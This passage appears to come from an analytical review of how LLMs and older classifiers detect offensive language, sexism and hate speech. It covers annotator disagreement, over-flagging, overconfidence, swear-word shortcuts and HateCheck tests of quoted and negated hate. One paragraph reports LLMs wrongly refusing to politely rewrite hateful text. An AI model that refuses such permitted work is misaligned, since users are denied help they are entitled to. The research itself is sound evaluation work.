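GPT-4o did about as well as one of the five annotators on both kinds of contested tweet, even though the annotator's own vote helped to make the majority. A sixth person would not have that advantage. Suppose that, before anyone votes, the share of the population that finds a tweet offensive is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If k of n annotators then choose a label, the chance that the next person also chooses it is (k + 1) / (n + 2). This gives 4/7, 5/7 and 6/7 for majorities of three, four and five out of five, and GPT-4o scored higher in all three cases. The starting assumption is crude, but a more realistic one would still put the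 sixth person below 60% on tweets split three to two.

The majority label depends partly on chance. If 40% of people would find a tweet offensive, a randomly drawn panel of five will produce an "offensive" majority 32% of the time. A detector that always matched the majority view of the whole population would label this tweet inoffensive, which would count as an error against about a third of panels.

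Results from prompting with examples fit this explanation. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 3,057 tweets with labelled examples in its prompt, using one offensive and one harmless tweet from each chosen level of annotator agreement. The best combination of levels raised accuracy from 80.11% to 83.87%. Accuracy rose from 79.76% to as much as 86.14% on tweets where annotators split 4 to 1, but never exceeded 63.90% on tweets where they split 3 to 2.

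They also fine-tuned the small Llama 3 on 1,800 tweets from each level of agreement. Its accuracy rose from 70.92% to 84.23% overall, from 66.45% to 85.81% on 4-to-1 tweets and from 54.09% to 64.37% on 3-to-2 tweets. The highest accuracy of any model on 3-to-2 tweets was 65.42%, by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. On 4-to-1 tweets, both fine-tuned models matched the majority label more often than the individual annotators did, 80% of whom were in the majority, but both were much less accurate on 3-to-2 tweets.

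The improvement may also have been specific to this dataset. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3 on one level at a time and tested it on a different collection, the Implicit Hate Corpus, accuracy rose from 58.87% to 59.35% at best.

The same pattern appears outside offensive language. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 LLMs and three doctoral students classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies under identical instructions. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the models disagreed mostly on texts that had also divided the students. Clearer instructions increased agreement among the students and between students and models, which suggests that some apparent model error comes from vague instructions.

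### Errors that the human comparison does not excuse

GPT-4o also misclassified about 270 of the 4,535 unanimous tweets. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that roughly 200 of these were tweets it flagged as offensive but all five annotators had judged inoffensive. Disagreement among annotators therefore can't explain these errors.

Lu and colleagues report that LLMs correctly classified only 45.77% of the harmless tweets on which annotators split 3 to 2, compared with 60% for a randomly chosen annotator. They conclude that LLMs tend to label uncertain posts offensive, but the tendency varies by model. GPT-4o's scores imply that it correctly classified about 61% of the harmless 3-to-2 tweets and 59% of the offensive ones, so it showed almost no such tendency. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores imply 23% and 91%. A forum that removed the posts Gemini flagged would have lost most of its borderline harmless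 posts, although Gemini's overall accuracy on 3-to-2 tweets was only six points below GPT-4o's.

Some of the over-flagging may come from the prompt, which listed profanity as offensive. The original annotators' instructions apparently did not, since Leonardelli and colleagues had to add profanity to them before relabelling the OffensEval tweets. A model that followed the prompt would flag "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" with full confidence, while the annotators split 3 to 2 on whether it was offensive.

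Lu and colleagues' examples show that wrong answers can have different causes. One tweet asks why the mayor of Minneapolis looks like "a more Soy version of Justin Trudeau". Four of five annotators and GPT-4o judged it offensive, but Llama 3 did not, probably because it didn't recognise "soy" as slang for a weak man, which a better model would know. Another tweet reads, "Doesn't have a kid's cancer charity he can draw from?" Four annotators thought it harmless, but GPT-4o flagged it. It is hard to say who was right without knowing who "he" is or what the charity has to do with him.

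### Swearing against sarcasm and rhetorical questions

The claim that LLMs do well on swearing and poorly on sarcasm and rhetorical questions comes from an appendix to the same work. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B on the tweets that Sandri and colleagues had categorized, and averaged the four models' F1 scores. Another table in the appendix gives the number of offensive and harmless tweets in each category, so readers can calculate the F1 score of a program that always answers "offensive". That score is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of tweets in the category that are offensive.

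| Category | Tweets | Offensive | Average F1 of four LLMs | F1 of always answering "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 588 | 71% | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Analogy | 86 | 52% | 71.2 | 68.7 |
| Rhetorical question | 87 | 34% | 61.6 | 51.3 |
| Ungrammatical | 18 | 44% | 57.1 | 61.5 |
| Sarcasm | 162 | 31% | 54.6 | 47.2 |

Lu and colleagues attribute the ranking to explicit markers, such as swear words, in the top categories. The last column suggests another explanation, which is that F1 for the offensive class rises with the share of offensive tweets. Of the swearing tweets, 71% were offensive, compared with 31% of the sarcastic ones. The four LLMs beat the constant answer by one point on swearing, seven on sarcasm and ten on rhetorical questions. These margins don't prove that the models understood sarcasm better than swearing, because F1 leaves little room for improvement on swearing,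 where the constant answer already scores 82.8. But the 29-point gap between swearing and sarcasm doesn't show that they understood swearing better either. Separate accuracies for offensive and harmless tweets, like those Sandri and colleagues published for BERT, would settle the question.

Lu and colleagues discuss the spread between models on the 91 reported-speech tweets, where Llama 3 70B scored 16.3 points higher than Mixtral. On rhetorical questions, GPT-4 scored 10.3 points higher than Claude, although the two scored similarly overall. A handful of different answers could produce gaps of this size, because only 27 of the reported-speech tweets and 30 of the rhetorical-question tweets are offensive. The ungrammatical category has only eight offensive tweets, which is too few to support any conclusion.

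The comparison is also limited because all these tweets were sampled for annotator disagreement. This excludes sarcasm that all five annotators recognised as an insult, as well as a plain "fuck you". The scores therefore describe only contested sarcasm and swearing, and a detector's error rates on either could be quite different in ordinary use.

### A 2026 model on Arabic comments about women

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on detecting sexism, a narrower category than offensive language. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each one. All three agreed on 65.9% of the comments. They prompted the model with the same definition of sexism they had given the annotators.

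GPT-5.6 Terra reached a macro-F1 of 0.799 on 1,347 test comments. AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT that the team fine-tuned on the other comments, reached 0.771. These two models and MARBERT, another fine-tuned classifier, misclassified 30–45% of the contested comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones, depending on the model and dialect. When three people split 2 to 1, a randomly chosen one differs from the majority a third of the time. Bazaid and Zubiaga therefore argue that much of the error on contested comments coincides with genuine disagreement, which agrees with the calculation for GPT-4o.

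The newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, still had a strong tendency to over-flag. It flagged 51–59% of the comments that only one of the three annotators had called sexist, whereas an annotator chosen at random would have flagged 33%. False positives made up 71–86% of its errors. AraBERT and MARBERT had a more even mix of false positives and false negatives, but they missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, compared with 3–11% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

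One coder sorted 245 of the models' errors by type. Of the 89 harmless comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra flagged, 35 gave religious advice, typically about how women should dress or behave. All three annotators had judged 23 of those 35 not sexist. It is unclear whether the model was biased against religious content or just differed from the annotators on gender norms, but moderators applying the annotators' standard would have had to restore the comments.

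Sarcasm accounted for comparatively few errors. The coder put 18 errors in a category that combined sarcasm, metaphor and insults aimed at an individual woman, and 14 under counter-speech, meaning replies that reject sexism. Nine of the 18 were sexist comments that only the two fine-tuned classifiers missed. Every system missed the same 14 sexist comments, six of which were sexist only in the context of the video or thread, which none of the systems received. The coder looked only at errors, so the counts don't measure how often the models classified sarcasm correctly.

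### Overconfidence

A model that matches the majority as often as a person does is still flawed if it doesn't indicate which answers a moderator should check.

Lu and colleagues measured confidence by asking each model about the same tweet five times. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the output, from 0 to 1. The share of "yes" answers, ŷ, served as the model's confidence that the tweet was offensive, and they compared it with the share of annotators who had said so, y, using the mean squared error over m tweets:

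MSE = (1/m) Σ (y − ŷ)²

GPT-4o's error was 0.05 on unanimous tweets, 0.13 on 4-to-1 tweets and 0.19 on 3-to-2 tweets. If three of five annotators call a tweet offensive and the model labels it offensive all five times, the squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the model labels it not offensive all five times, the squared error is 0.36. A model that never changed its answer and matched the majority on 60% of these tweets would average 0.24, so GPT-4o's answers varied only a little. The team measured self-consistency as the kappa between a model's repeated answers, and it stayed above 0.75 even on the 3-to-2 tweets.

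This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. At temperatures of 0 and 0.25, a model will nearly always give the same answer again, whatever the question. People are consistent too. When Bazaid and Zubiaga repeated 96 earlier comments in later sessions, their annotators gave the same label 93.4% of the time on average. Repeating the question doesn't reveal whether someone with a settled opinion about a tweet knows that others would disagree.

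In one version of their prompt, Bazaid and Zubiaga told GPT-5.6 Terra that three Arabic speakers had judged a comment and asked how many had called it sexist. They counted an answer of one or two as a prediction of disagreement. On the combined test set, these predictions had an F1 of 0.400, while predicting disagreement for every comment would have scored 0.470.

They also measured how often the model's averaged answers ranked a contested comment as more doubtful than a unanimous one. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked 60% of such pairs correctly, as did a simple classifier based on word frequencies, while guessing would get 50%. This is better evidence of overconfidence than the repeated questions, because the model could report doubt but often reported it about the wrong comments.

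In the 2025 tests, labelled examples in the prompt made GPT-4o more accurate on tweets on which annotators split 3 to 2, but raised its confidence error there from 0.192 to between 0.198 and 0.211, depending on the examples. Fine-tuning the small Llama 3 only on evenly split tweets cut its error on such tweets from 0.229 to 0.167, but gave lower overall accuracy than other training mixtures did.

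The way developers train models to reason may be part of the cause. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that LLMs trained with rewards for answers that a program can check were better at predicting the majority's label than the proportion of annotators who dissented. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, instead rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model for matching the annotators' split, and reduced the average gap between its stated confidence and their votes on MD-Agreement from 0.27 to 0.16.

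Disagreement between models may be a more useful warning than one model's uncertainty. In the 2025 tests, pairs of LLMs generally had a kappa above 0.6 on tweets that annotators labelled unanimously, but many pairs fell below 0.4 on tweets that split annotators evenly, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a kappa of only 0.28. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using these disagreements to choose which texts people should review. Their evidence comes from political texts, and a platform would have to pay to run several models on every post. This method would also miss posts that all the models get wrong in the same way, such as the sexist comments whose meaning depended on a video the models were not given.

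## Experiments on swear words as a cue

On contested tweets with swearing, four LLMs scored barely higher than a program that always answers "offensive". That score could reflect either good judgement about swearing or a tendency to flag it. To find out which, researchers need texts that separate swearing from offence, such as harmless swearing, insults without swear words, and pairs of sentences that differ only in the swear word.

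### Why swear words are easy to learn

A swear word is evidence of offence by itself, so a detector can use it without combining it with the rest of the sentence or thread. The same few swear words also recur throughout the training data, whereas people rarely word a sarcastic insult the same way twice. Artificial training data may be even more repetitive. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) finds that LLMs writing toxic sentences tend to overuse one common swear word where people use several.

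Swearing correlates with the offensive label. Suppose 13% of 10,000 posts are offensive, and half of the offensive posts and 5% of the harmless ones contain a swear word. Then 650 of the 1,085 posts with a swear word, or about 60%, are offensive.

| | Swear word | No swear word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 650 | 650 | 1,300 |
| Harmless | 435 | 8,265 | 8,700 |

A detector that flags every post containing a swear word classifies 8,915 posts correctly. Its accuracy is 89%, compared with 87% for a detector that never flags anything. The swear-word detector misses half the offensive posts, and 435 of its 1,085 flags (40%) are wrong.

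Training a classifier on these posts can produce the same rule. Take a logistic regression with a single input x, which is 1 if the post contains a swear word and 0 if it doesn't. The best fit is b = ln(650/8,265) ≈ −2.54 and w = ln(650/435) − b ≈ 2.94. That gives a probability of 0.60 for posts with a swear word and 0.07 for the rest, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags every post with a swear word and no others. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means that the model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but isn't what makes the label correct. A larger model can do better, but only if it finds some other pattern in the 650 insults without swear words, which may share little wording.

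Some annotation guidelines make the shortcut correct by definition. OLID counts any profanity as offensive. The survey instructions in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) describe offensive language as text that "contains offensive terms" without targeting a group. The labelling rules for *LionGuard 2* (2025), a moderation system built for Singapore, treat strong swearing about a situation as a violation, with a complaint about hot weather as the example. If annotators applied such a rule to the 10,000 posts, the 435 harmless posts with swear words would be labelled offensive. Without any change to the word list, its accuracy would rise from 89% to 93.5%, and all its flags would be correct.

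That success would not carry over to a platform that doesn't treat profanity alone as harmful content. Hamdy (2021) notes in *Neural Models for Offensive Language Detection* that major platforms have this policy.

### Harmless swearing and clean insults

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a general check for shortcuts, which tests a model on examples where the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. For swear words, the check measures how often the model labels harmless posts with swear words as offensive. If it does so significantly more often than for harmless posts without them, it may be relying on the swear words. The check is only a first screening, because harmless posts with swear words may also be angrier or ruder than other harmless posts.

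Older systems did badly on the 18 harmless examples with swear words in the benchmark from *Critical Perspectives* (2023). Perspective API rated all of them toxic, and GPT-3, given a few labelled examples in its prompt, rated 83% of them toxic.

Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024), in *Please note that I'm just an AI*, ran a larger comparison on sixteen LLMs, from small open models to GPT-4. They asked each model whether each of about 4,500 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, was offensive. They used a word list to find 1,522 posts with profanity, then a second list to find 1,043 posts among the rest with words associated with stereotypes. They then compared how often the models and the human annotators called the posts in each group offensive.

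The smallest model, OPT-IML-1.3B, applied the label "offensive" almost exclusively to posts with profanity and found only 21% of the offensive posts in the main test set. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the most accurate models, with GPT-4 reaching an F1 of 0.88 on offensive posts. But both flagged posts with profanity considerably more often than the annotators did, and both missed some offensive posts in the stereotype group. The Dolly models were among the worst at the task even though they did not rely particularly on profanity.

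Annotators also called posts with profanity offensive more often than other posts, so a good model should flag them more often too. The evidence of over-reliance is that the models flagged these posts even more often than annotators did. The comparison can't show whether the models were responding to the swear words or to something else in those posts. All these models are now obsolete.

The *AustroTox* dataset can be used to measure how well a detector would work if it relied only on swear words. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2024) collected 4,562 comments for it from the forum of the Austrian newspaper *DerStandard*. Students, who also saw the article's title, judged whether each comment was offensive and separately marked any vulgar words.

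| | Vulgar | Not vulgar |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 1,106 | 712 |
| Not offensive | 437 | 2,307 |

One harmless vulgar comment in the guidelines reads, in translation, "yes anyway, the Ministry of Finance obviously paid for it ... wtf". A rule that flags every vulgar comment would wrongly flag all 437 harmless ones and miss the 712 insults that contain no vulgar language. Its scores, calculated from the counts above, are still close to those of the language models the team tested.

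| Method | F1, offensive | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every vulgar comment | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GBERT Large, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 0.76 | 0.81 |

On macro-F1, GPT-3.5 scored no higher than the rule, and GPT-4 without examples scored four points higher than the rule. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because it relies on vulgar words that people had already identified, many of them in Austrian dialect. The annotators also interpreted vulgarity broadly enough to include the German for "stupid", so deciding whether a word was vulgar partly meant deciding whether it was an insult.

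Similar scores don't prove that the models were using the rule. GPT-4 was poor at finding the words that annotators had marked as vulgar, with an F1 of about 0.4 against 0.7 for the fine-tuned models, yet it was the best at detecting offensive comments when given five examples. Pachinger and colleagues didn't report the models' errors on the 437 harmless vulgar comments, which would have been the most direct evidence.

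*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 30,000 news comments that human annotators had not labelled toxic. A smaller model had sorted the comments by whether they contained offensive terms, which included insults and slurs as well as swear words. All eleven LLMs wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with such terms than of those without.

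The team also tested GPT-4o on harmless posts from two other collections. Roughly half of its false positives contained no offensive term, but in all three collections, harmless comments without offensive terms outnumbered those with them by at least three to one. An even split of errors therefore means that a harmless comment was at least three times as likely to be flagged if it contained an offensive term.

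The same problem affects a finding in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), which examined LLMs that wrongly refused to rewrite hateful text politely. Swear words appeared in about 20% to 60% of the refused texts, depending on the dataset, and the paper concludes that they influence refusals less than the text's meaning does. These percentages can't show how much swear words influence refusals without the corresponding percentages for the texts that the models agreed to rewrite.

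### Adding, removing and replacing swear words

Editing a sentence gives stronger evidence because the rest of the wording stays the same. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test AutoMod, the machine-learning filter that the streaming service Twitch offers for live chat. The researchers sent over 107,000 comments through AutoMod in private channels. With its hate filters at their strictest, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments, and about 90% of the hateful comments it missed contained no profanity.

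The team then took 110 offensive posts that AutoMod had missed, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced the name of each group with a slur for that group. AutoMod blocked all 110. That was correct, and a slur does make a post worse, but the original posts were already offensive. The experiment shows that adding a slur was enough to make AutoMod block posts whose other offensive content it had missed. It doesn't show how AutoMod would treat ordinary swearing in harmless posts.

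Ye, Song and colleagues, in *Profanity as a cue*, a paper for a Japanese conference in March 2026, covered harmless sentences too. They tested Perspective API, the moderation model Llama Guard 3, and general LLMs with 8 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The sentences came from HateCheck, a set of short English texts written to test specific abilities of hate-speech detectors. The team made three kinds of edit:

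- Masking: a blank marker replaces the swear word, so "The fucking train is late again" loses its second word.
- Tagging: a label replaces the swear word and shows only that there was profanity there.
- Adding: a general swear word goes at the end of a sentence that had none.

Masking the swear words in harmless sentences is the clearest of these tests, because a complaint about a train isn't hate speech with or without the swear word. Masking raised accuracy on these sentences sharply, often to nearly 100%, so the swear word alone had been causing many of the false positives. Accuracy changed most for Perspective and least for Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1.

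Masking profanity in the hateful sentences made every system miss more of them. This result is harder to interpret because the hateful group apparently includes HateCheck's sentences with slurs, and removing a slur can remove the hate. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some masked sentences may no longer have been hateful. Tagging caused much smaller drops than masking, which suggests that the systems relied more on the presence of profanity than on the particular word.

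Adding a swear word to hateful sentences that had none had little effect on the LLMs, but adding one to harmless sentences that had none caused many false positives. The team assumes the harmless sentences stay harmless after this change, but some may not. For example, adding "Fuck." after the neutral sentence "A Muslim family has moved in next door." makes it sound hostile. Some of the answers counted as false positives were therefore probably reasonable.

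Adding swear words to harmless sentences reduced accuracy more in the larger models than in the smaller ones. Wang and colleagues, however, found that larger models produced fewer false positives in general. The newer swear-word comparison involves only a few models of fairly similar size, so it is weak evidence that scale increases reliance on swear words. Its results on step-by-step reasoning are also doubtful, because the reasoning prompt told models to check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful.

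### Detection or habit

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) supports Llama 3's good result on harmless swearing. It tested three models on HateCheck with a range of definitions of hate speech. Llama 3 wrongly flagged 5.7% of the harmless sentences with profanity, compared with 26.2% for Flan-T5, an older model. Llama 3 did far worse on other harmless sentences, such as those with reclaimed slurs or quoted hate.

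Ye and colleagues also tested their systems on REACT, a collection of Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans sentences with separate labels for hate and profanity. Nobody edited these sentences, so the results avoid the problems with masking and adding words. The table gives average accuracy when the prompt contained no examples, except for the first row, which gives the share of cases where two annotators agreed.

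| | Hateful, clean | Hateful, profane | Harmless, clean | Harmless, profane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 92% | 95% | 96% | 86% |
| Perspective API | 13% | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 81% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 80% | 97% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64% | 80% | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74% | 90% | 97% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77% | 96% | 97% | 83% |

On harmless sentences, profanity lowered agreement between annotators by 10 points. It lowered accuracy by 6 points for Llama 3.1 and 10 for the smaller Qwen 3, so these two had no more trouble with harmless swearing than people did. Accuracy fell by 20 points for both Llama Guard 3 and the larger Qwen 3. The paper calls Llama Guard 3 robust on HateCheck, but that robustness didn't carry over to REACT.

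The gap is larger and more consistent for hateful sentences. The language models recognised 80% to 96% of the hateful sentences with profanity but only 57% to 77% of those without, while annotators agreed almost equally often on both. The profane sentences may also have been blunter in other ways, which would explain some of the difference.

Detectors that are "good at swear words" therefore differ in how much they rely on those words. AutoMod mostly just flags explicit words, and Perspective, which recognised 13% of hate without swearing, is not much better. The LLMs of 2024 and 2025 can detect hate without swearing, and most of them can usually tell when a sentence with swearing is harmless. But swearing still makes them more likely to flag a post, so their results on offensive posts that contain it overstate how well they understand those posts.

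Telling a model to overlook casual swearing doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older models a policy against toxic wording. The models had to ignore mild, joking or quoted toxic words unless these were severe, repeated or dominant. On 20,000 news comments, they were only 57% to 63% accurate, and most of their errors were false positives.

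Under a separate policy covering only the author's harmful intent, GPT-5.2 found 33% of the violations in the same comments and Gemini found 25%. The reference labels are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues derived them from another model's scores. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority vote of five human annotators matched these labels 82% of the time for toxic wording and 84% for intent. The models did much better on some other datasets, with accuracies of 81% to 86% for toxic wording on a collection from OpenAI.

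Newer models also have shortcuts that don't involve swearing. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.25 million crowd-labelled news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. All seven LLMs in the study over-flagged comments containing the word.

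Like a swear word, "you" is a reasonable clue that a comment is toxic, since people usually address an insult to someone, but most friendly replies also contain it. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic and changed its answer when Yue replaced "you" with "they".

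## Controlled tests on quoted and reported hate

Tests of reported speech keep a hateful phrase the same and change the words around it. For example, "Immigrants are scum" is hate speech, whereas "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" condemns it. A detector that flags both sentences recognizes the phrase but fails to distinguish asserting it from condemning it.

Both sentences follow templates in HateCheck, the set of test sentences that Ye and colleagues edited for their swear-word experiments. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (*HATECHECK*, 2021) built the set to find specific weaknesses that don't show in an overall score.

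### How HateCheck works

Functional testing comes from software engineering. Testers give a program inputs written to check one behaviour and compare the outputs with the correct ones, without looking at how the program works. HateCheck does this for 29 functions, each with its own set of short texts that all have the same correct label. For example, one function covers hateful sentences with swearing, and another covers harmless sentences with swearing.

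Röttger and colleagues chose the functions by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee described how people quote a hateful remark to call out its author and the quotation gets "picked up by the system". The team began with 59 candidate functions and kept those they could test with a single English text and label without controversy. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, so HateCheck has no test for sarcasm.

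Eighteen of the functions cover hateful sentences, and the other 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. The team filled in 460 templates, such as "[group] are scum", with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. This produced 3,495 sentences, and the team wrote another 406 individually.

Five trained annotators then labelled each sentence, and at least four of them agreed with the intended label for 99.4%. The team removed the other 22 sentences and all others built from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless. Disagreement among annotators can therefore explain few of the errors on HateCheck, unlike those on the contested tweets in MD-Agreement.

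### Results in 2020 and 2021

Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers and two commercial services, all now obsolete. They trained BERT 1 on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues, and BERT 2 on a larger set of about 100,000 tweets. The commercial services were Two Hat's SiftNinja and Perspective API, whose identity-attack score the team used with a cutoff of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of sentences each detector labelled correctly.

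| Function | Example | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising statement (hateful) | "[group] are scum." | 91 | 81 | 99 | 10 |
| Denouncement that quotes hate (harmless) | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| Denouncement that refers to hate (harmless) | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 29 | 30 | 18 | 79 |
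| Negated hate (harmless) | "No [group] deserves to die." | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Reclaimed slur (harmless) | A group member's friendly use of a slur | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Neutral mention of a group (harmless) | "I live with two [group]." | 21 | 59 | 84 | 100 |
| Question (hateful) | "Why is it that all [group] are repulsive?" | 81 | 75 | 99 | 9 |
| Swapped letters (hateful) | "I haet [group]." | 70 | 59 | 89 | 11 |
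| Missing letters (hateful) | "[group] are a cancr." | 59 | 48 | 74 | 0 |
| Missing spaces (hateful) | "Deathto all [group]." | 68 | 51 | 80 | 14 |
| Extra spaces (hateful) | "I want to k i l l all [group]." | 44 | 38 | 74 | 23 |
| Digits for letters (hateful) | "[group] lives aren't worth sh1t." | 48 | 44 | 68 | 16 |

Perspective flagged nearly all the dehumanising statements, but it also wrongly flagged 84% of the denouncements that quoted hate and 96% of negated statements like "No Muslim deserves to die."

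BERT 1's errors on the denouncements are weaker evidence of trouble with quotation, because it also flagged 79% of neutral sentences such as "I live with two Muslims." The name of a group was often enough to trigger it. Perspective flagged only 16% of the neutral sentences, so the group name alone can't explain its errors on quoted hate. But it flagged almost half of the compliments, such as "[group] are great", so those errors may be partly due to a group name combined with strong feeling of any kind. An overall score would not separate these explanations.

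SiftNinja's high scores on the harmless functions are misleading because it flagged hardly anything. It caught only 9% of the hateful sentences, yet it flagged 20% of the denouncements that quoted hate.

BERT 1's results on reclaimed slurs depended on the word. It flagged none of the 15 reclaimed uses of "bitch" and only 2 of the 19 reclaimed uses of a slur for Black people, but all 47 reclaimed uses of three words for gay people. A classifier that recognised friendly use would not have failed completely on some words and almost never on others. Röttger and colleagues suspect that gaps in the training data caused many of the errors, because the two BERT classifiers had the same design but different weaknesses. They recommend training on more counter-speech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs.

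The question function is fairly easy. Its example contains the word "repulsive", so it tests only whether a detector catches an explicit insult phrased as a question, not an implied one such as "Has anyone from that country ever done an honest day's work?" HateCheck also has no function for harmless questions, so Perspective's 99% doesn't show that it can tell a rhetorical question from a sincere one.

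### Small language models

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* repeated the test in 2025 with three small language models, using many definitions of hate speech with each. These are the average percentages of correct labels.

| Function | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denouncement that quotes hate | 6 | 23 | 15 |
| Denouncement that refers to hate | 20 | 58 | 31 |
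| Negated hate | 63 | 92 | 78 |
| Reclaimed slur | 29 | 95 | 52 |
| Hateful question | 99.8 | 75 | 91 |
| Five kinds of altered spelling | 92–99.9 | 67–78 | 75–84 |

All three handled negation far better than Perspective had in 2020, and Llama 3 recognized most of the altered spellings. None of them handled quotation well. Mistral scored 95% on reclaimed slurs because it flagged slurs less often in general, and it also missed 39% of the sentences that used slurs hatefully.

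Llama 3 mislabelled more harmless sentences when the prompt defined hate speech. The researchers grouped counter-speech, negation, reclaimed slurs and similar harmless sentences into one class, and Llama 3 mislabelled 48% of that class when the prompt contained no definition. The error rate rose to 60% with a basic definition and 67% with a longer one that listed protected characteristics and warned that hate can be implicit and use irony. The warning could do little to make up for the extra errors, because Llama 3 already missed fewer than 2% of HateCheck's indirectly phrased hateful sentences.

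A longer definition that instead made an exception for attacks on someone's personality or opinions gave an error rate of 54%. With the same exception, Mistral misclassified fewer misleading harmless sentences (23%, down from 35%) but missed more indirectly phrased hate (29%, up from 19%).

The paper suggests that Llama 3 may have seen HateCheck in training, since it did best when given no definition. It may have, but it also got 94% of the cases in one harmless function wrong, which is unlikely for a model that had memorised the labels.

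### Seven definitions of hate speech

A bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology examined the effect of definitions more closely. Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, gave all 3,728 sentences to Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models from 2024. The prompt told the model that it was a content moderation system, supplied a definition and asked for one of two labels. It contained no examples and didn't ask for any reasoning. Only the definition changed between runs:

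- Basic: language that explicitly targets a protected group with abusive or insulting content.
- Intent-based: language that intentionally expresses hostility, contempt or discrimination. Strong language alone is not enough.
- Restrictive: only statements that explicitly endorse harm, exclusion or negative judgement. References to hate speech and criticism of it don't count.
- Meta-inspired: a summary of Meta's policy, including its exception for people who repeat hateful speech to condemn or report it.
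- Reddit-inspired: attacks on marginalised or vulnerable groups, with context and patterns of behaviour taken into account.
- Croatian: public incitement to violence or hatred, from Article 325 of Croatia's Criminal Code.
- Theoretical: a set of formal criteria that protects race, religion and several other characteristics but expressly leaves out gender.

Llama 3's overall accuracy hardly changed, staying between 0.84 and 0.86. Its accuracy on denouncements that quote hate ranged from 0.03 to 0.34.

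| Definition | Overall accuracy | Harmless flagged | Hateful missed | Quoted hate | Referenced hate | Negated hate | Reclaimed slurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.84 | 43% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Intent-based | 0.84 | 41% | 4% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Restrictive | 0.84 | 36% | 7% | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Meta-inspired | 0.85 | 39% | 3% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
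| Reddit-inspired | 0.86 | 32% | 6% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Croatian | 0.84 | 47% | 2% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Theoretical | 0.84 | 42% | 4% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The overall score conceals the failure because only 173 of the 3,728 sentences are denouncements that quote hate.

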